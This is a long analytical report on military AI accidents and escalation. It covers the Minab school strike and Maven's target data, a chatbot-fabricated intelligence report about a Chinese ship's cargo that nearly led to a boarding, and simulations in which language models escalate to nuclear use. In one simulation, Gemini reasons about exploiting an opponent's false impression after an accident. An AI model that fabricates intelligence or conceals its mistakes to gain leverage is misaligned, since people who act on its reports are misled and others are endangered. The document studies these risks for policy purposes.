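An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. According to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, he later said he was not certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation.

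Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. The results indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

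An American official gave CNN a different explanation. He said an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the strike needed a deeper inquiry by people outside Central Command. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study. Outsiders cannot judge between these explanations without the report. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections.

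The armed forces changed their methods before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its reviews of planned targets before a strike.

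These changes address the failure that Bloomberg's sources described, but Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst rejects a target because of a warning and nobody updates the entry, the same building can reappear on a later target list. Better warnings may also lead staff to check less themselves. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings they already had. If that is right, more warnings will help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them.

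### What the strike depended on

A correct record would almost certainly have saved the school. The record stayed wrong partly because the intelligence system was complicated, with several databases that did not exchange information. But the problem was a missing connection rather than a hidden one, and auditors had warned about the database, so this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The case better fits Ding's argument in *Machine Failing* that armed forces often leave known faults unrepaired. The opacity of neural networks had no known role, and finding out that the record was years old did not require understanding a model's inner workings.

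The strike could also have happened without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military agency and their databases did not show the embassy at that site. Maven's larger contribution may have been to increase the number of targets. If one target record in 500 is wrong enough to cause a mistaken strike, a force that attacks 100 targets on the first day can expect 0.2 mistaken strikes, and one that attacks 1,000 can expect two, even if its staff check each target equally well. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not traditionally given Iran's navy high priority, so if the first wave had been smaller, Minab might have been left until later.

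The Americans had set the pace themselves, and more time would probably have helped if people had used it to look at new evidence. If commanders had sent old records back for checking, as the reported warnings recommended, a recent satellite image would have shown a playground. On CNN's account, this is the clearest point at which a different decision would have prevented the deaths. But several reviews in earlier years, when there was no rush to start a war, had left the entry unchanged.

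Staff cuts made a late check less likely. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to reduce civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had fallen from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. As a hypothetical example, if the team had ten working days to examine 1,000 targets, ten people would each have had to examine ten a day, while one person would have had to examine 100. With that workload, even a diligent reviewer might never have opened the Minab file.

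Automation bias probably mattered less than the missing reviewers, because staff who distrusted Maven would still have needed time and another source to check its output. It may have mattered more if trust in Maven convinced staff that they could do without a second review, but the reports do not establish whether it did.

Secrecy about the strike began after the deaths, so it cannot have caused them, and there is no report that secrecy kept the 2019 note out of the official database. It mattered afterward, because Central Command restricted findings that might have prevented another mistake. There is even less evidence that fear of a rival contributed. Pressure to adopt AI may have encouraged the use of Maven, but the urgency that morning came from the plan to attack Iran.

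### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the second incident on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the spring, an intelligence report had circulated through the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, a finding that existed nowhere outside the report.

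*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a small newsletter's retelling of CNN's story, gives the fullest description of how the false report originated. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it on.

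That second step may have done more harm than the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen looks like something to check, but officers learn to treat a report in the usual format as the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. This report apparently contained no obvious sign that its main finding came from a machine.

The military went well beyond discussing the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. The newsletter instead attributes the aircraft detail to a fifth person and one of the two sources who described the boarding preparations.

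Shortly before the operation, someone checked where the finding had come from and discovered the error. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at a special operations command, but its account may confuse the analyst with the report's author. The newsletter says only that someone examined the report and that officials stopped the operation. It is unclear whether the check was routine or happened because one person was curious.

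The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. The names of the ship and the chatbot are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot was an old commercial model with a poor record or a government system that officials had approved for such work.

One unnamed source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but the boarding party might have found ordinary cargo and left, and Beijing might have protested without using force. Something similar happened in 1993, when the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, and the dispute ended there. But China had agreed to that inspection, and no account suggests that it had agreed to the boarding in 2026. If a sailor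 had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, American troops might have been in a fight that neither government wanted.

By this report's definitions, the boarding would have been a miscalculation, and any fighting that followed an inadvertent escalation. American officers would have chosen to board the ship, expecting to stop a nuclear shipment, while Chinese leaders would have known only that foreign troops had seized one of their ships.

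### What the false alarm depended on

The false report would not have existed without the chatbot's error, but the Yinhe affair shows that people can produce a false report about a Chinese cargo unaided. The chatbot added speed and polish, and it mixed sources in a way that made the error hard to trace. An analyst who writes that a ship carries a certain part can usually point to the message or document that supports the claim, whereas a chatbot can produce the same sentence from several documents, none of which supports it.

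The analyst's trust in the output was probably just as necessary, because a check against the original intelligence should have shown that nothing in it supported the finding. Too little is public to tell whether the analyst showed automation bias in the strict sense. If the officers who acted on the report did not know that AI had produced it, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format, and would not have known that a warning about automation bias applied to them. A label saying that AI had produced the report might have alerted them.

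A cargo ship at 15 knots covers less than 30 kilometres an hour, and aircraft can track it. Unless the ship was about to reach port, commanders could have waited a day for someone to confirm the cargo. They prepared to board before anyone had done so, and found the error just in time. A crew with an apparent missile on its screen would not have had time to wait, so the incident is weak evidence of how often people would catch a similar error in air defence.

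Secrecy may have made the conclusion harder to check. Any officer could have looked up the public shipping data, but fewer would have had access to the intercepts, and a reader who sees only part of the evidence may assume the rest supports the conclusion. This is an inference from how classified reporting works, since no source identifies who had access. Secrecy also kept the incident from the public for months, though other American units may have heard about it through official channels.

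Fear of falling behind has a stronger link to this incident than to Minab. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind a rival such as China in military AI. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon planned to give leading AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels". Several officials complained that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. With a slower introduction, this analyst might have had clearer rules, or no chatbot. But nobody has reported when the command got the tool or what training came with it, so the link is plausible but unproved.

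### Why the causes multiply

In both incidents, a false belief became dangerous only because several checks failed or came late. The risks at each step of the causal chain multiply, so modest changes in each can together have a large effect. The following figures are invented. Suppose a country's forces make 10,000 automated identifications a year on a tense border, and that each will lead to an attack unless someone finds an error in it.

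| | First case | All four rates doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Wrong identifications | 10 | 20 |
| Share of errors that people miss | 20% | 40% |
| Mistaken attacks | 2 | 8 |
| Share that the other side reads as deliberate | 25% | 50% |
| Attacks read as deliberate | 0.5 | 4 |
| Share of those answered with force | 10% | 20% |
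| **Clashes a year** | **0.05** | **0.8** |

The first case gives an average of one clash every 20 years. Doubling all four rates makes clashes 16 times as frequent (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), or one every 15 months. An official looking at a single row would not expect this. If she learns that supervisors now miss 40 per cent of errors instead of 20, she may think the danger has doubled, which would be true if nothing else had changed.

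The multiplication also means that the other side's suspicion would not matter if people caught every error. The ship incident ended at the table's row for catching errors, because someone caught the error before the boarding. At Minab nobody caught the error, but the later rows did not apply because Iran was already fighting back for other reasons.

One cause can change several of the rates in the table at once, although the table treats them as independent. A commander who wants 1,000 targets in a day increases the number of identifications and leaves less time to check each one. Secrecy can keep a fault in service longer, and after an attack it gives the victims less reason to believe that a fault was to blame. When software is rushed into service, it can make more errors, and its users may not know what it fails to check. A report of nuclear cargo may also seem more believable in wartime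 than in a quiet year, so the officers who could stop a mistake are more inclined to accept the report.

Averages conceal this. Suppose the error rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but half the year's identifications happen in calm periods and half in crises:

| | Calm | Crisis | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that people miss | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Attacks read as deliberate | 10% | 40% | 25% |
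| Of those, answered with force | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| **Clashes a year** | **0.001** | **0.108** | |

The simple averages are the same as in the first case, but the total is now 0.109 clashes a year instead of 0.05. Almost all the risk comes from the crisis half. A force that measures its supervisors' performance during quiet months would find that they miss only one error in ten, and would learn very little about how they perform in a crisis.

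But the rates need not all rise together, because leaders may become more careful about using force when they can see a war coming. Suppose they answer 18 per cent of apparently deliberate attacks with force in calm periods but only 2 per cent in a crisis, and the other rates stay the same as in the table. The total then falls to about 0.02, less than half the first estimate, even though supervisors miss more errors in a crisis and the other side is more suspicious. The danger therefore depends heavily on how leaders behave after the first deaths, and neither Minab nor the Chinese ship provides evidence on that.

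## Whether accidents lead to war

A mistaken attack leads to a clash only if the other side answers with force, and a clash leads to war only if both governments keep fighting. Sceptics think leaders nearly always stop before that point. Most of their evidence comes from wars that began before armed drones existed, so researchers have also used wargames, and more recently language models, to study what might follow an incident with newer weapons.

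### The case against accidental war

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the wars fought since 1700 in *The Causes of War* (1973) and concluded that none of them was accidental, because each time somebody had decided to fight. Leaders had often not intended the war to last so long or kill so many people. Blainey thought wars begin when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger, so that each expects to gain more by fighting than by giving way. On this view, a border incident is at most the occasion for a war. Governments will settle the incident unless they want to fight, in which case they would soon find another occasion without it.

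Blainey's conclusion is partly true by definition. If a war counts as deliberate whenever someone orders the fighting, hardly any war can be accidental, because armies seldom fight for long without orders. But a deliberate order can still be a miscalculation. In the river example, the southern generals miscalculated when they ordered the shelling of the drone base, and they would not have done so without the malfunction. Blainey's own theory makes misjudgement the usual cause of war, so it conflicts less than it first seems to with the claim that accidents can lead to war.

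The standard counterexample is the First World War, in which, by the familiar account, rigid mobilisation timetables forced governments into a war that none of them wanted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argued that leaders in St Petersburg and Berlin knew that a general Russian mobilisation would lead to war, and that Russian ministers pressed for it because they already considered war unavoidable, not because their generals had taken the decision away from them. If Trachtenberg is right, leaders who understand the consequences of a military process can decide whether to start it. That is less reassuring for autonomous systems, because a minister may not know that her drones return fire automatically.

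In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among all wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in those cases, the attackers had other motives. Reiter thought such wars were rare partly because firing first harms a state politically.

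This is good evidence that fear of a surprise attack seldom starts a war on its own. But Reiter counted only wars, not the crises that ended peacefully, so we can't tell from his count how often such fear leads to war when it arises. Three wars would be a lot if leaders had felt strong pressure to strike first only ten times since 1816, but very few if they had felt it a thousand times. Many of the clashes in the causal claim would also begin with retaliation for an attack that had already happened, rather than with fear of a surprise attack.

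The fighting near Beijing in July 1937 comes closer to an accident that led to war. Japanese troops on a night exercise by the Marco Polo Bridge heard shots and found that one of their soldiers was missing. He soon came back, but by morning Japanese and Chinese troops were fighting. Local truces failed, and within weeks the incident had grown into a war that lasted until 1945. Blainey could answer that both governments chose to send reinforcements and that Japan had been taking Chinese territory for years. The incident may therefore have determined only when the war began.

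### Incidents that went no further

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed US Navy surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which Washington denied. Relations were already bad because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran a year earlier. Trump prepared to bomb Iranian targets but called off the strikes, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The drone had cost $130 million, but as Lin-Greenberg recounts in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Trump stressed that it had no crew and said a death "would have made a big, big difference".

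The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Later events fit that explanation. In December 2019 a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and days later killed General Soleimani. Iran replied with the missile attack that preceded the loss of flight 752. Still, Trump had other reasons for restraint in June, including his promises to keep out of new wars in the Middle East, and a single case is not enough to tell which reasons mattered. Iran had also fired on purpose, so the case is evidence of how leaders respond to a loss, but not of whether they can recognise an accident.

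India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals, provided a better test of that on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres past the border and crashed near a small town. India took two days to admit the mistake, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry, but did not fire back. However, there was only one missile, nobody died and the two countries were not in a crisis.

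Restraint after one incident may not extend to the next. President Kennedy held back in 1962 after Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. But according to White House minutes that Lin-Greenberg cites, he said that if the other side fired on more aircraft, the United States should destroy Cuba's anti-aircraft missile sites from the air. A fault shared by many drones could cause several incidents in one night and exhaust that kind of restraint.

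### How much a quiet record proves

Critics of the sceptics point out that some of the historical record is very short. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. People can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use, so the taboo against using the weapons may look stronger than it is, which Payne calls survivorship bias.

If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1 per cent a year, the world would get through 80 years without one about 92 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, it would still do so about 45 per cent of the time. The past 80 years without nuclear war make a risk of 10 per cent a year very hard to believe, but they are weak evidence for telling a small risk from one that most people would find intolerable.

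The record for conventional war is much longer, so the sceptics have better evidence. But weapons rarely crossed borders by mistake in that period, and autonomous weapons could make such mistakes more common. If one fatal accident in 500 leads to war, a century with five such accidents per decade will probably pass without an accidental war. With 500 per decade, there would be an average of one war every ten years, even if leaders were just as careful. Leaders also need time to be careful, and the automatic exchanges of a flash war would leave them none until after the first battle.

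### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Trump's remark about the Global Hawk suggests that governments react much more strongly to deaths than to lost equipment. Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits this. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the two incidents differed in other ways, and the second may have seemed worse partly because it followed the first.

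Lin-Greenberg designed wargames in which only the aircraft varied. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia was in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally, and used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three an MC-12 Liberty with its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

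All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed milder measures, such as complaints at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the disputed area. One of them threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. If the kind of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes, out of seven, would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence from so few games, and Lin-Greenberg also checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers.

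The teams' discussions suggest some of the reasons. Every team that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, but no team that had lost a drone did. Only teams that had lost people expressed anger or a wish to punish Katunia. Yet nearly all the teams, including two of the three that recommended strikes, worried that retaliation might cause a larger fight than they wanted. Planners can evidently see the danger of escalation and still accept it when their own people have died.

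The games had no opposing players, so they stopped before Katunia could respond. The participants also recommended action to a commander and did not have to answer to voters or live with the consequences. Real leaders have sometimes been more cautious after worse losses. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 people on board. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike.

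Drones can also lead to more incidents, because governments send them on missions for which they would not risk a crew. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg describes the result as "new rungs on the escalation ladder". States can put pressure on each other by shooting down drones, without killing anyone. Whether this makes a serious fight less likely depends on how often they do it. Suppose a state loses one crewed aircraft a year and retaliates with strikes half the time. If it switches to drones, loses ten a year and retaliates after one loss in ten, its strikes will double, even though it is much more restrained about each loss. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to weaken restraint, especially in a state with few drones.

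This gives little reason to expect restraint after a drone kills soldiers by mistake, because the victims' government is then in the same position as the teams that lost the MC-12.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe a wargame set in a future East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance the power of China, which dominates the region. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast.

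The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, describes the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, American hackers cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched.

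China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the fleets near the islands and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

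RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong adds in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. The sequence of moves fits unexpected escalation better than escalation caused by speed. The surprising steps were a blockade and a submarine campaign, which take hours or days, and Japan and the United States decided for themselves to sink the submarine. The missile defences, the fastest systems in the exercises, did not provoke anyone. People seem to have misunderstood what the machines were doing even when they had time to think.

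Deaths mattered here as they did in Lin-Greenberg's games. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, and Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that play was different afterwards. China may have thought it safe to attack an empty cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft, but those attacks brought out the forces that killed its submariners. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attacker who knows that a ship carries 200 sailors can expect a serious response to sinking it. If states respond with restraint when they lose a drone, the loss is less dangerous, but others may also be more willing to shoot drones down.

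RAND's analysis distinguishes between who makes the decisions and who is in physical danger. Escalation is least likely if people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can stop the machines and losing machines is easier to bear than losing people. It is most likely if machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were close to the first arrangement and China to the second. That made the allies less likely to escalate but let China choose when the conflict would intensify, so a government may doubt that the safer arrangement is worth adopting.

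All this evidence comes from one game. RAND did not run a second version with slower machines or with people making all the decisions, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation was due to autonomy. Different players might never have ordered the blockade. The weapons were also imaginary, so someone had to assume how they would behave. The game shows that a plausible series of moves can lead from autonomous weapons to deaths nobody planned, but not how likely this is.

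### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run a simulated crisis hundreds of times if language models replace the human players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had a model act for each of eight invented nations over 14 turns, and compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and with no pattern the researchers could predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

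*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed with the details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests the models were poor stand-ins for people with different characters. All the models in these two experiments are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

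Payne, who works at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises in February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two players led nuclear-armed rivals and chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what they would really do without knowing the other's choice.

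At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

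No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games with no time limit and in every game with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot be sure that the time limit alone made the difference.

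The game also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one case, it had chosen a series of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

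This is a small example of the causal claim, since the other side saw only the attack. Some of the models' written reasoning also suggests a difficulty that the claim leaves out, which is that a side could gain from being feared after an accident, as long as it did not admit the mistake. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. A human government might make the same calculation after a malfunction.

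But Payne's results exaggerate the danger in several ways. The accidents could only make a move more violent. Some players were told that they might not get another opportunity. Every game had a winner and a loser, whereas real leaders can agree to end a crisis with neither side winning. Real leaders also fear nuclear war in a way that a model writing about an invented country may not reproduce.

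A larger test gave much less alarming figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Here too, newer models have replaced the Claude, Gemini and GPT versions. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model advised and adding sentences that made the threat seem graver. They gave each model every prompt five times.

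In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. That share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in what those states say they would do.

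Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Some of it arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long, but GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its games. The rest of the gap probably comes from playing against an opponent that keeps escalating, and from rules that reward winning.

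### From simulations to command systems

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions on nuclear war. A language model is more likely to influence a leader through the reports and lists of options she receives, as a chatbot influenced the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship.

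The simulations therefore test, at least in part, a different job from a military adviser's. Payne's models acted as heads of state with no staff to contradict them. Jensen and colleagues made theirs choose from a fixed list, whereas a good adviser might first ask for more information or suggest private talks. When a check on part of the sample allowed "None of the above", models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, which Jensen and colleagues warn could change its behaviour. Their benchmark has no answers from human experts, so it cannot establish whether a staff officer would recommend nuclear threats more or less often than the models did.

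The finding most likely to carry over is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that answer, but if ten officers ask separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will. An officer who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, and then present its answer as independent support.

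Simulations are also an inexpensive way to find conditions under which a system's advice changes sharply, such as the deadline that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Testers could then try those conditions on the system a command uses, with the command's own staff. The percentages from the simulations do not show how likely war is, because the designers chose how often accidents happened, how desperate the scenarios were and what counted as winning.

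### Forces that can survive a first strike

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the effect of AI on nuclear risk will depend fundamentally on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a country could still use to retaliate after an enemy's first strike. A government that trusts these forces can wait while people check a warning. One that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has more reason to let software detect an attack, or even retaliate, without waiting for a person. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

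The Soviet Union built a system like this, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and send up rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

Trust in the technology also matters, and Horowitz expects it to change over time. When a technology is new, people may rely on it more than its performance justifies, and he thinks AI is most dangerous to stability in this period. After some failures, they may trust it too little even though it has improved, and ignore software that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their trust should come to match how well it works.

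One objection is that AI could weaken the forces on which the argument depends. Drones might follow the lorries that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. Horowitz replies that after finding a launcher, an attacker would still have to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 8 per cent, and on average two or three would survive. But if the threatened country thinks a new tracking system might work, it could put its missiles on a more dangerous footing even though the system would have failed.

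Secure forces also do not prevent errors. The United States had missile submarines at sea when NORAD's screens showed false attacks in 1979 and 1980. Horowitz's argument better explains why such alarms can end harmlessly, as the Soviet war scare of 1983 also did. But he acknowledges that if the world avoided accidental nuclear war mostly by luck, adding AI to nuclear systems is risky even for secure states.

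Some governments may also automate for reasons unrelated to their enemies. Horowitz suggests that an autocrat who distrusts his officers may prefer software to people who could disobey him, even if his missiles would survive a first strike. A secure second strike would then not be enough to keep a person in control. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems, so this remains a prediction.

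The theory is least helpful for small clashes, which is where the causal claim begins. Political scientists have long argued that secure nuclear forces can make limited fighting more likely, because each side expects the other to stop before the fighting becomes nuclear. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. Horowitz notes a further danger when nuclear and conventional forces share a command network. An army that jams the network to stop a drone attack could also cut off its rival's access to its own nuclear weapons, and the rival might take this as the start of a first strike.

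## Which measures act on which cause

Secure nuclear forces do little to prevent small clashes. To reduce these clashes, governments have to act earlier, by reducing errors, improving the checks that should catch them and easing the other side's suspicions. Few measures do all three. Better tests of the Patriot, for example, would not have protected the school in Minab, where the fault was an outdated database entry.

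### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define which levels are appropriate. It also does not require a person to approve each attack.

Most of its other requirements address complexity. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an adaptive enemy, and look for unexpected behaviour. When the software changes, they must check that the safety features still work.

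Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. A big change to its algorithms, its targets or where it will operate requires new approval. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, and supervised defences such as the Patriot are exempt. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, no weapon had needed the senior review. Officials have since declined to discuss particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous one.

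The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon, so its testing and review rules would not have covered Maven's target recommendations or the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and, as CSIS notes, requires yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces.

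Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, so officials could not drop it by rewriting a policy. Weapons would have to record why they selected a target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's testing office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

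Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon has set target dates for the command's career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None of the dates she lists is for testing or weapon reviews.

### Limits and tests

Unlike most other remedies for complexity, limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire work even if nobody understands the software. Suppose there is one tractor that looks like a rocket launcher in every 10 square kilometres. A drone that searches 5 square kilometres will encounter an average of 0.5 such tractors, and one that searches 500 will encounter 50. The smaller search area cuts the expected number of mistakes by 99 per cent, even if the drone gets no better at distinguishing tractors from launchers.

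A limit on targets, such as the narrower criteria the board of inquiry wanted, would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003. But a narrow limit will also keep the weapon from engaging some real threats. Limits on area would not have helped in Minab, because the missiles went exactly where their planners sent them.

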